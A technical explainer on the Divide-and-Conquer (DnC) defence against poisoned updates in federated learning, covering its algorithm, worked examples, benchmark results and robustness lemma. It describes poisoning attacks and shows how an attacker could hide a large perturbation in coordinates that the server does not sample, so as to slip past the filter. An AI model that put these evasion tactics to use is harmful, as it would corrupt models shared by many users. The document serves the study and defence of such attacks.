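# Subset-sampling defences in federated learning: DnC and the attacks that exploit what it does not inspect

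## Poisoned updates and why a server inspects only part of them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. The participants, or clients, send changes to the model to a central server, which coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at WeBank among its uses.

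The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether a client computed its update honestly, and a client that sends a harmful update can poison the model for everyone. Many defences try to detect harmful updates, and some reduce computation by judging each update on a random sample of its entries or by working with random subsets of clients. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced the best known of these sampling defences, Divide-and-Conquer (DnC).

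### One round of training

At the start of a round the server broadcasts the current model, a list $\theta_t$ of $d$ numbers. Each client trains on its own data and uploads an update, a vector $u_i$ of $d$ numbers. The update is either a gradient (the direction in which the client's loss rises fastest) or the change of weights that local training produced. Its entries are its coordinates, one for each parameter of the model. With $n$ clients who send changes of weights, a server that simply averages then sets

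$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

and starts the next round. (With gradients it subtracts the average, multiplied by a step size.) In some systems a few dozen or a few hundred organisations all take part in every round. In others there are millions of phones, and the server picks a small number of them each time.

Averaging is the simplest aggregation rule (a procedure that turns $n$ updates into one), and a single client can make the average any value it chooses. Suppose four of five clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for one coordinate. To make the average −10, the fifth sends 5 × (−10) − 4 = −54, since (4 − 54)/5 = −10. In general, a client that wants the average to be $T$ sends $nT$ minus the sum of the other updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same attack works against every weighted sum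 in which no weight is zero. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates, but a rough guess works nearly as well because averaging divides any error in the guessed sum by $n$.

### What attackers want, and what they know

Benign clients follow the protocol, while malicious clients, which the literature calls Byzantine, may send any vector. Of the $n$ clients, $m$ are malicious, a fraction $\varepsilon = m/n$. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume that $\varepsilon < 1/2$, because no aggregation rule can help a server when most of its clients are malicious.

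In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model worse on every input. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change its output on particular inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack that uses a planted trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. An attacker can tamper with the training data, for instance by changing labels, or write the malicious update directly. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr study untargeted attacks in which the attacker writes the update directly, and they designed DnC to defend against them.

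They sort attackers by two pieces of knowledge:

| Attacker type | Knows the benign updates | Knows the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | yes | yes |
| agr-only | no | yes |
| updates-only | yes | no |
| agnostic | no | no |

All four types of attacker see the model that the server broadcasts. An attacker who cannot see the benign updates trains honestly on the malicious devices' data and uses the resulting updates in their place. Knowing less weakens the attack, but not by much. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 50 clients of which 20% were malicious, the best-informed attacker reduced the accuracy of a model protected by a rule called Multi-Krum by 36.8 percentage points, while the agnostic attacker reduced it by 31.7.

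### Krum, medians and spectral filtering

Krum, which comes from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one update and discards the rest. As *Cronus* (2019) explains the rule, it rests on the assumption that benign updates lie close together. The server gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \text{nearest}(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 ,$$

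and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example above, with one malicious client, each score sums over two neighbours. The two clients that sent 1.0 score 0.04, the one that sent −54 scores about 6,000, and the server takes 1.0. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the score ran over all clients, one group of malicious clients could send far-off vectors that drag the overall average away, and an accomplice could sit exactly on that average and win.

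Multi-Krum wastes less honest work because it averages several updates. In the original version, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update and runs Krum again on the rest. Blanchard and colleagues also mentioned a faster version, which takes the $k$ updates with the lowest scores in one pass, but left open whether it is safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define Multi-Krum as this one-pass version and give the first proof that it is robust.

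The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed, treat each coordinate as a separate small problem. For coordinate $k$ the median rule outputs $\text{med}\{u_{1,k},\dots,u_{n,k}\}$. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages what remains:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x ,$$

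where $U_k$ holds the surviving values. On the five numbers above the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 1/5$ drops −54 and 1.2 and gives about 0.93, a little low, because the attacker has cost the server an honest value at the other end.

Spectral filtering looks at all coordinates jointly, and it needs the notion of covariance. Take two coordinates and four benign updates, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). They scatter equally in every direction, with variance 0.5. Now add a malicious update at (5, 5). The average moves to (1, 1). Subtracting it from each update gives the centred updates, and their covariance matrix is

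$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(u_i-\bar u)^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates, and the off-diagonal 4 is their covariance, which is positive because the coordinates now rise and fall together. The variance is 8.4 along the line through the origin and (1, 1), and only 0.4 at right angles to it. This line is the top direction, the one along which the centred updates vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred updates). The server projects each centred update onto this direction and squares the length of the projection, which gives 32 for the malicious update and at most 4.5 for the benign ones. A spectral filter removes or down-weights the updates with the largest values, then repeats until the variance along the top direction is no larger than benign updates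 could produce.

### Why the number of coordinates matters

Any of these rules would work if updates had only two coordinates, but neural networks have millions. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) point to models approaching billions.

In this example, 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the model has $d$ = 1,000,000 coordinates. Benign updates scatter around a common centre, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The noise adds up across coordinates, so a benign update lies about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ = 1,000σ from the centre, and two benign updates lie about 1,414σ apart. The ten malicious clients all send the centre plus 0.5σ in every coordinate, so no single entry looks odd. Their update is about 1,118σ from each benign one, closer than the benign updates are to one another, so Krum selects it and the server's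 step is off by 500σ. The median shifts by about 0.32σ per coordinate, or 320σ in all. Both rules are meant to improve on a plain average, which would have moved by only 100σ.

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes attacks that use this slack. They spread the perturbation, which is the difference between a malicious update and the benign average, across most coordinates. The slack also allows a concentrated perturbation. If the malicious clients send the exact centre but move a single coordinate by 1,000σ, their update lies 1,414σ from the benign ones, no further than those lie from each other, and Krum selects it again. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr credit this observation to El Mhamdi and colleagues. The median resists this attack because ten outliers among fifty values can shift it only slightly in any one coordinate.

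The theorems have the same weakness. Krum's guarantee holds only if the true gradient is longer than $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, where $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $m$. For 50 clients with 10 malicious, $\eta$ is about 20, so with a million coordinates the gradient would have to be about 20,000σ long. Larger batches of data reduce σ, but the gradient also shrinks as training converges, and the guarantee then no longer holds. For the median and the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues left $d$ out of their main error rates and warned that the dependence on it might not be optimal. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the dependence explicitly. With $N$ data points per client, the part of the error bound due to malicious clients grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{N}$ for the median and as $\varepsilon d/\sqrt{N}$ for the trimmed mean.

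Newer results can hide the problem in their units. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the worst case of

$$\kappa^{*} = \sup \frac{\lVert \text{aggregate} - \text{average of the uncorrupted updates}\rVert^2}{\text{variance of the uncorrupted updates}} .$$

The numerator is the squared bias. For 50 clients with 10 malicious, the bounds place $\kappa^{*}$ between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum when it averages 40 updates. These figures do not include $d$, but the variance in the denominator is summed over all coordinates. In the example, that sum is $d\sigma^2$, so even a $\kappa^{*}$ of 1 allows a bias of 1,000σ.

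Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, also note that a bound on the summed variance usually hides a dependence on $d$, but they put the main blame for the poor rates of the median and the trimmed mean on the rules themselves. The summed variance (the trace of the covariance matrix) is $d\sigma^2$, while the variance along the top direction (its spectral norm) may be only $\sigma^2$. Even with the spectral norm as the yardstick, those two rules can err by at least the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$. Filtering does better. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the rates are

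$$\text{median, trimmed mean: } \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon d}{N}+\frac{d^2}{nN}} \qquad\qquad \text{filtering: } \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{N}+\frac{d^2}{nN}} .$$

So $d$ disappears from the term with $\varepsilon$ and stays in the term that comes from having limited data.

The million-coordinate example shows both parts of that result. Along the direction of the spread perturbation, benign updates scatter by about σ and the malicious ones sit 500σ from the centre, so a server that knew this direction would detect them. But the server has to estimate the direction from 50 updates, and with a million coordinates, noise alone creates directions with a total squared scatter of about $d\sigma^2$. The attack at 0.5σ per coordinate produces 2.2 times as much, so the top direction is the attacker's, and the malicious updates score about 16 times as high as the benign ones. At 0.1σ per coordinate, the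 attack produces only 0.28 times as much, so the filter picks a direction created by noise.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that the error bounds of all the robust rules they cite depend on the dimension $d$, and call this the curse of dimensionality. That fairly describes the bounds as a whole, but for filtering, the attacker's contribution to the bound does not depend on $d$. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) still lists very high dimension as a limitation of the whole standard theory.

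Defences also differ in how much computation they need. Krum takes on the order of $n^2(d + \log n)$ operations, which grows only linearly with $d$ (Krum does not fit Zuo and colleagues' remark that distance-based rules grow faster than that). Spectral filtering seems to need far more. A covariance matrix for a million coordinates has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr estimated that decomposing the matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, though faster methods avoid this, and concluded that a server could not run spectral filtering on full updates.

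### Judging on a sample, averaging the whole

Their way out was to look at fewer coordinates. The server draws a coordinate sample $R$, a random set of $b$ of the $d$ coordinates, and cuts every update down to those entries. It judges the short vectors and arrives at a set $I$ of clients to keep. Then it goes back to the full updates and outputs

$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} u_i ,$$

an average over all $d$ coordinates. It has to go back, because the model needs a new value for every parameter. With $d$ at a million and $b$ at, say, 10,000, the server inspects 1% of the coordinates and aggregates 100% of them.

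Sampling coordinates barely weakens detection of the spread perturbation. The ratio between attack and noise stays at 2.2 when the server inspects ten thousand coordinates, each shifted by 0.5σ, instead of a million. The concentrated perturbation alters only one coordinate, which has a 1% chance of being sampled. In the other 99% of draws, the malicious updates match the centre of the benign ones on every sampled coordinate, so they look at least as ordinary as any honest client's update. If the server then keeps 40 updates, including all ten malicious ones, a shift of 1,000σ in each moves the average in the altered coordinate by 250σ. The attacker can also go beyond 1,000σ, because that limit came from distances over the full update, and the server now computes distances only over the sample.

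Zuo and colleagues state in their introduction, citing earlier work, that sophisticated attacks can easily bypass DnC and similar methods by hiding perturbations in the unsampled coordinates. But the attacker must submit an update before the server draws the sample, and DnC can draw several samples and keep only the clients that pass on all of them. The protection this gives depends on how many coordinates the attacker needs to alter and how likely the draws are to miss every altered coordinate.

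## How DnC works and how it did in its first tests

DnC is a spectral filter that runs on a sample of coordinates. It takes the round's $n$ updates and four numbers supplied by the server: $b$, the sample size; $m$, the number of malicious clients the server expects; $c$, the filtering fraction, which together with $m$ determines how many clients to drop; and *niters*, the number of times to repeat the check with a fresh sample. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give the pseudocode in their Algorithm 2.

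### The algorithm, line by line

Lines 1 to 3 read the inputs, create an empty list for the sets of clients that pass, and start a loop that runs *niters* times. Line 4 draws the coordinate sample $R$, and line 5 keeps only the sampled entries of each update $u_i$, giving a vector $\tilde u_i$ of $b$ numbers.

Lines 6 and 7 centre these short vectors by subtracting their average, $\mu$. That average includes the malicious updates, since the server has not yet identified them. The centred vectors form the rows of an $n \times b$ matrix.

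Line 8 finds the top direction $v$ of this matrix, as a vector of length 1. Line 9 gives every client an outlier score, the squared length of its projection on $v$:

$$s_i = \langle \tilde u_i - \mu,\, v\rangle^2 .$$

Because of the square, a client scores high if it lies far from the average on either side.

Line 10 keeps the $n - c\,m$ clients with the lowest scores, and line 11 stores that set. Each new pass uses a new sample and starts again with all $n$ clients, including those just dropped. After the last pass, line 14 intersects the stored sets, leaving only the clients kept in every pass. Lines 15 and 16 average those clients' full updates, with all $d$ coordinates included, and output the result.

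As printed, line 9 of the pseudocode mistakenly subtracts $\mu$ from the full update $u_i$, which has $d$ entries, while $\mu$ and $v$ have only $b$. The accompanying explanation describes projecting the centred vectors, so the sampled update must be meant. Shejwalkar's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, reprints the line unchanged. Nothing that a client writes outside $R$ can alter its score in that pass, but the printed line could mislead a reader into thinking that a change anywhere in the update would affect the score.

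DnC also has no clustering step. Zhang and colleagues describe the algorithm correctly in their survey of defences, but credit it with "majority-based clustering" when they discuss their results. DnC ranks clients along one line and cuts at a fixed position, whatever the scores look like. It therefore drops $c\,m$ clients in every pass, whether nobody is attacking or twice that many clients have enormous scores. A full spectral filter would continue until the variance looks normal, whereas each pass of DnC checks a single direction once.

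Sampling reduces the work. With 50 clients and $b$ = 10,000, the matrix holds 500,000 numbers, compared with 50 million for the full updates of a million-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the computation takes on the order of $b^3$ operations, or $10^{12}$ here, but that seems too high. The server needs only one direction, which it can find from the 50 × 50 table of inner products between the rows. Computing that table takes about $n^2 b$ = 25 million multiplications. Even so, DnC was slow when Zhang and colleagues timed 17 defences on a small image-recognition network. It took 735 times as long as plain averaging, while Krum, Multi-Krum and the median were among the rules that took 15 to 53 times as long. They attribute DnC's slowness to the matrix decomposition. If the implementation computed the whole decomposition but used only one vector from it, that would explain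 at least part of the gap.

### An example with six coordinates

Five clients each send an update with six coordinates, and one client, E, is malicious. The server samples two of the coordinates ($d = 6$, $b = 2$, $m = 1$, $c = 1$, one pass). E sends the benign average in every coordinate except coordinate 6, where it sends 9.

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
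| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| E (malicious) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

Suppose the server draws coordinates 2 and 6. Their averages are 1.0 and 2.6, so the centred vectors are (−0.1, −1.7), (−0.1, −1.6), (0.3, −1.6), (−0.1, −1.5) and (0, 6.4). Nearly all the variation is in coordinate 6, so the top direction is (0, 1). The scores, from A to E, are 2.89, 2.56, 2.56, 2.25 and 40.96. The server drops E, and the other four average 1.0 in coordinate 6, which is the correct value.

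Now suppose the server draws coordinates 1 and 2 instead. Both averages are 1.0, and the centred vectors are (0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, −0.1), (0, 0.3), (0, −0.1) and (0, 0). The top direction is again (0, 1), which now corresponds to coordinate 2. The scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.09, 0.01 and 0. E has the lowest score, and C, an honest client with a slightly unusual entry, has the highest. The server drops C and averages the full updates of A, B, D and E. In coordinate 6, the average is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 9.0)/4 = 3.0.

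A plain average of all five clients would have given 2.6. So when the sample misses the altered coordinate, DnC does worse than no defence, because it removes an honest client and so raises E's share of the average from a fifth to a quarter.

Of the fifteen possible pairs of coordinates, five include coordinate 6, so the chance of catching E is 1/3, or $b/d$. Over many rounds, DnC would output about 1 when it catches E and about 3 when it doesn't, for an average of 2.3, which is hardly better than 2.6. E is also not limited to sending 9. If it sends 900, DnC outputs about 226 when the draw misses coordinate 6, because E's score in those draws is zero whether it sends 9 or 900.

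A second pass can improve or worsen the result. If the server draws coordinates 1 and 2 in the first pass and 2 and 6 in the second, it drops C and then E, and A, B and D average 1.0 in coordinate 6. If it draws 1 and 2 in the first pass and 1 and 3 in the second, it drops C and then B, and A, D and E average 3.67 in coordinate 6. Two passes remove E with probability 5/9 and worsen the result in most of the remaining cases.

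### What the settings do

The sample size $b$ sets the chance that a pass inspects any given coordinate. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used 10,000 throughout. The layer sizes they report for their MNIST network imply about 407,000 coordinates, so each pass inspected 2.5% of them. Their Purchase network has about 718,000, so each pass inspected 1.4%. Setting $b$ to the total number of coordinates, $d$, would inspect all of them but lose the computation saved by sampling.

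Each pass drops $cm$ clients, where $m$ is the number the server believes to be malicious. At $c = 1$ it drops exactly that many, a smaller $c$ drops fewer, and a $c$ above 1 would add a safety margin but discard honest updates. The server therefore has to know or guess $m$. Zhang and colleagues' summary table of defences marks DnC as not needing a bound on the number of attackers, but Algorithm 2 lists $m$ among its inputs. If ten clients are malicious and the server sets $m$ to 5, at least five of them survive a single pass even when the scores rank everyone perfectly. If the server sets $m$ to 10 and there is no attack, it discards a fifth of the honest updates in every round. On iid data this seems to do little harm. Without attacks, the models that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained with DnC came within 0.3 percentage points of the best that other robust rules achieved.

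The number of passes, *niters*, is the hardest setting to judge. With a million coordinates and $b$ = 10,000, one pass has a 1% chance of inspecting a given coordinate, and five passes have a $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%, chance. But each pass drops $c\,m$ clients, so if the passes drop different clients, the total can reach *niters* · $c\,m$. With 50 clients, $m = 10$, $c = 1$ and five passes, all 50 could be dropped. Algorithm 2 does not handle an empty set, so line 15 would then divide by zero.

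Five passes that each drop ten clients would remove all 50 only if no client were dropped twice. If every pass detects the same attack, they all drop the same ten malicious clients, and the 40 benign clients remain. If the samples miss the attack, each pass drops ten of the 40 benign clients instead. When each pass picks its ten independently at random, about 40 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 9.5 benign clients remain after five passes, along with all ten malicious ones. The attackers' share of the average then rises from 20% to 51%, whereas a single pass would have raised it to only 25%.

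Against a perturbation in one coordinate out of a million, going from one pass to five raises the chance of detection by about four percentage points and roughly doubles the damage when detection fails. This is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because clients with unusual data may score high in every pass, and the passes would then overlap more in which clients they remove. In a model with only 20,000 coordinates, where each pass inspects half of them, five passes include a given coordinate at least once 97% of the time, so repetition looks worthwhile.

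Public implementations differ in the number of passes. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.aggregators*, from a software library with ready-made aggregation rules, uses five by default, although it cites the 2021 paper as the source of the rule.

| Settings | $b$ | $c$ | *niters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, iid data | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, non-iid data | 10,000 | $(n-1)/n$ | 1 |
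| Blades, default | 10,000 | 1 | 5 |

The unusual value of $c$ for non-iid data has almost no effect. With 60 clients in a round, 12 of them malicious, the server drops 11.8 clients instead of 12, before rounding. Zhang and colleagues give the settings for their benchmark, FLPoison, in the configuration files of its code, not in the paper. Two published results for "DnC" may therefore come from rules that behave quite differently on the same attack.

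The first tests of DnC ran a single pass per round (*niters* = 1), so the intersection in line 14 had only one set and did nothing. These tests provide no evidence about how much protection repeated draws give.

### The first tests on iid data

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC on three iid datasets with 20% malicious clients. They split the CIFAR10 images among 50 clients, the MNIST handwritten digits among 100, and the Purchase shopping records among 80. They trained two networks, Alexnet and the deeper VGG11, on CIFAR10. The model trained on Purchase had to sort the records into 100 classes. The attackers knew every benign update.

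The first tests ran DnC against six kinds of attack. The small shifts of *A Little Is Enough* and an attack Fang and colleagues had designed against Krum came from earlier work. Min-Max and Min-Sum work without knowledge of the aggregation rule. Min-Max sends an update that is no farther from any benign update than the two most distant benign updates are from each other, and Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances. The fifth was the best of the attacks the two researchers had tailored to other aggregation rules. The sixth was an adaptive attack, which searches for the largest perturbation that still leaves all malicious clients in DnC's final set.

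The table shows attack impact in percentage points. The last column gives the worst result of whichever earlier rule kept the highest accuracy under its own worst attack. AFA (adaptive federated averaging) discards updates whose direction differs too much from the weighted average.

| Data and network | Accuracy without attack | DnC, worst of the five non-adaptive attacks | DnC, adaptive attack | Best earlier rule, worst attack |
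|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Alexnet | 67.6% | 4.3 | 6.1 | 36.8 (Multi-Krum) |
| CIFAR10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 3.4 | 6.3 | 32.5 (Multi-Krum) |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 (AFA) |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 (AFA) |

DnC brought a large improvement on CIFAR10, where the Alexnet model's accuracy under the worst attack was 61.5% with DnC and 30.8% with Multi-Krum. On Purchase and MNIST, the two easier tasks, there was little left to gain. The paper's introduction reports bigger improvements on these tasks, with the accuracy lost to attacks falling from 11.6 to 1.8 points on Purchase and from 4.4 to 1.9 on MNIST. But the starting figures match the median's results, and AFA had done much better than the median. The paper also reports that DnC raised the worst-case accuracy on MNIST from 90.7% to 94.3%, but the 90.7% comes from subtracting AFA's accuracy loss from the median's accuracy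 without an attack. AFA's own worst-case accuracy was 94.0%, so the gain is 0.3 points. That is too small to be meaningful, because each result is an average of three runs, and in the same experiments chance was enough to make a less informed attacker look 3.9 points stronger than a better informed one.

AFA was not competitive with DnC overall, though, as it lost 47.0 points under its worst attack on CIFAR10 with Alexnet. In these tests, DnC did well on all three datasets, which no earlier rule did.

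Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute DnC's robustness to the filter itself, citing a lemma under which a spectral method can separate benign from malicious updates if their averages are far enough apart. They tested this by recording how many malicious clients DnC let through and how far the malicious average was from the benign one. On CIFAR10 with Alexnet, DnC removed the malicious updates of every attack except the adaptive one, which got through only by staying so close to the benign average that it did little harm. On MNIST, Min-Sum and the attack by Fang and colleagues also got past the filter with very small shifts. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* partly got past with a large shift, which the filter should have caught, yet it reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suspect that it pushed in a direction that does not matter much for MNIST. If so, the small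 loss is partly due to the dataset.

The accuracy reported for each run is that of the best model from any round of training, so an attack that let the model learn and ruined it later would hardly register. All six attacks also spread their perturbation over many coordinates (against the benign average, against its signs or along the standard deviations), and sampling hardly helps to hide a perturbation of this kind. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reasonably assumed that an attacker cannot know which coordinates the server will draw. But an attacker can gamble on the draw without knowing it, as client E did in the example, and they did not test such an attack.

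### A few clients per round

In a second set of tests on CIFAR10, the server picked only 10 of the 50 clients in each round. The attacks were generally weaker against DnC and the other rules, but with Alexnet, Krum lost 19.9 points to the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, up from 9.9 in the first set. DnC lost 3.4 points to the adaptive attack with Alexnet, while the trimmed mean, the best earlier rule, lost 14.0 to the strongest attack against it. With VGG11 the figures were 4.1 and 8.7. DnC lost at most 0.6 points to the five non-adaptive attacks with Alexnet and 2.0 with VGG11.

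Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain the weaker attacks by the fact that many rounds include hardly any malicious clients, so the attacker cannot sustain the attack. When a server draws 10 clients from 50, of whom 10 are malicious, it gets two malicious ones on average, none in 8% of rounds and three or more in 31%. A server that sets $m$ to the expected two would therefore let at least one malicious client through in nearly a third of rounds, however good its scores are. Since DnC still lost so little, occasionally letting malicious clients through seems harmless if the perturbation is modest, but it would not be if the perturbation were very large.

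### Non-iid data

The last test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. Each of its 3,400 clients holds characters written by one person, about 227 on average, and the server picked 60 clients per round. DnC reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack. Under attack, its accuracy depended largely on whether the malicious clients could see the benign updates.

| Attack on DnC, FEMNIST | Benign updates known | Benign updates unknown |
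|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to a rule | 48.1 | 12.7 |
| Min-Max | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 11.7 |
| Adaptive | 78.6 | 10.2 |

An impact of 79.3 points leaves accuracy at 7.3%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that the benign updates of such different writers do not point in a common direction, so DnC cannot reliably tell the malicious ones apart. The six-coordinate example shows how this can happen, because one honest client's unusual entry produced the top direction in the second draw. With 60 writers, the honest updates differ much more, and their differences may well dominate the top direction. If they do, the server drops the writers with the most unusual data and keeps the attackers.

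The other rules suffered too, but not all of them as badly. Against attackers who knew the benign updates, the trimmed mean lost at most 29.7 points and kept an accuracy of 57.0%, about 50 points more than DnC. Multi-Krum, which like DnC selects a set of clients and averages it, collapsed to 7.1%. Against attackers who did not know the benign updates, the order was reversed. DnC kept 73.9%, while the trimmed mean fell to 61.5%. (The paper compares DnC with Krum instead and gives Krum's figure as 66.4%, but Min-Sum took Krum down to 61.3%.)

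Knowledge of the benign updates probably matters so much on FEMNIST, when it made little difference on CIFAR10, because of how the data are distributed. With iid data, the attacker can estimate the benign updates well from the malicious devices' own data. With data from a dozen other writers, the estimate is poor, and a perturbation tuned to the wrong benign updates is easier to detect.

The importance of the 79.3-point result depends on whether such an attacker exists. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that an attacker who knows both the benign updates and the aggregation rule has limited practical significance and is mainly useful for showing the worst case. In his dissertation, Shejwalkar went further, concluding that federated learning is highly robust in practice even with simple defences that need little computation, and that many of the strong attackers in the literature, and therefore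 many of the strong defences against them, are of little practical use. That conclusion makes DnC's worst result less worrying, but it also weakens the case for DnC.

### A later comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested DnC again in 2025, on MNIST and CIFAR10 with other networks, against eight untargeted attacks, none of them tailored to it. When clients held iid data and sent one gradient per round, DnC's average accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 was 75.2%, compared with 57.4% for plain averaging. On MNIST, the figures were 95.1% and 71.2%. As the malicious fraction on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, DnC's average accuracy fell by about 1%, while Krum's fell by about 35%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not design DnC to stop targeted attacks, which succeeded on MNIST 53.2% of the time against DnC and 32.5% of the time against Multi-Krum.

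Here too, DnC did poorly on non-iid data. With an uneven mix of classes on each client and one gradient per round, it averaged 52.3% on CIFAR10, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging and 61.0% for the median. When the clients trained for several rounds on their own data before reporting, DnC reached 75.4% on the same uneven data, and plain averaging 56.8%. Zhang and colleagues think that longer local training evens out small deviations between clients and amplifies large ones, which makes attackers easier to detect. If so, DnC's weakness on non-iid data depends partly on how the server schedules the training. On MNIST, however, longer local training with uneven data raised DnC only from 66.1% to 74.5%, compared with 97.6% on iid data.

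## What DnC's theorem guarantees and what sampling does to it

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cite their Lemma 1 for DnC's robustness. The lemma requires a minimum distance between the benign and malicious averages. It applies to a server that inspects whole updates and knows their exact statistics, but a server running DnC has perhaps 50 updates and inspects a small part of each.

### The lemma

The lemma treats updates as random draws. Benign updates come from a distribution $B$ with mean $\mu_B$, malicious ones from a distribution $M$ with mean $\mu_M$, and the server receives a mixture $U$ in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ comes from $M$. Let $\mu_U$ be the mean of the mixture and $v$ its top direction. $B$ and $M$ are ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off $t$ such that

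$$\Pr_{X\sim B}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_U, v\rangle| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim M}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_U, v\rangle| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon .$$

So less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the benign updates lies beyond the cut-off, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the malicious updates lies inside it. DnC's outlier score is the square of the same projection.

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2 and that neither distribution has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. According to the lemma, the two are then separable whenever

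$$\lVert \mu_B-\mu_M\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} .$$

With 20% malicious clients, the squared distance between the malicious and benign averages must be at least 30σ², a distance of about 5.5σ, regardless of the number of coordinates. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, where a typical benign update lies 1,000σ from the centre, malicious clients could avoid meeting this condition only by keeping their average within 5.5σ of the benign one. Even if DnC dropped ten benign clients and kept all ten malicious ones, the aggregate would move by only 1.4σ.

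Separability does not guarantee that the server can remove the malicious updates by dropping the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the largest projections, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude that it does. With 40 benign and 10 malicious clients, the definition allows seven benign clients beyond the cut-off and one malicious client inside it. If those seven benign clients have the largest projections, a server that drops ten clients removes all seven and only three malicious ones. Dropping 15 would remove at least eight of the malicious clients. The method that the lemma comes from drops 1.5 times the presumed number of bad items, but the tests of DnC used $c = 1$.

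### The proof and its origin

Write $\Delta$ for $\mu_B-\mu_M$. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

$$\Sigma_U = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_B + \varepsilon\Sigma_M + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top} .$$

The last term is the variance that the gap between the groups adds along the line joining their averages. The variance along the top direction must be at least as large as this addition, and the scatter within the groups can supply no more than σ² of it. Hence

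$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ \le\ \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 .$$

Under the lemma's condition, this gives $\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, so the top direction points roughly from one group towards the other. (The published proof ends this line with $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, which is too small for the next step.)

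The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction $\sigma^2/t^2$ of a distribution lies more than $t$ from its mean in any given direction. If the cut-off is $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ beyond the benign average, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the benign updates exceed it. The malicious average is on the other side of $\mu_U$ and, if $\varepsilon$ is small, much further from $\mu_U$ than the benign average is, so few malicious updates fall inside the cut-off.

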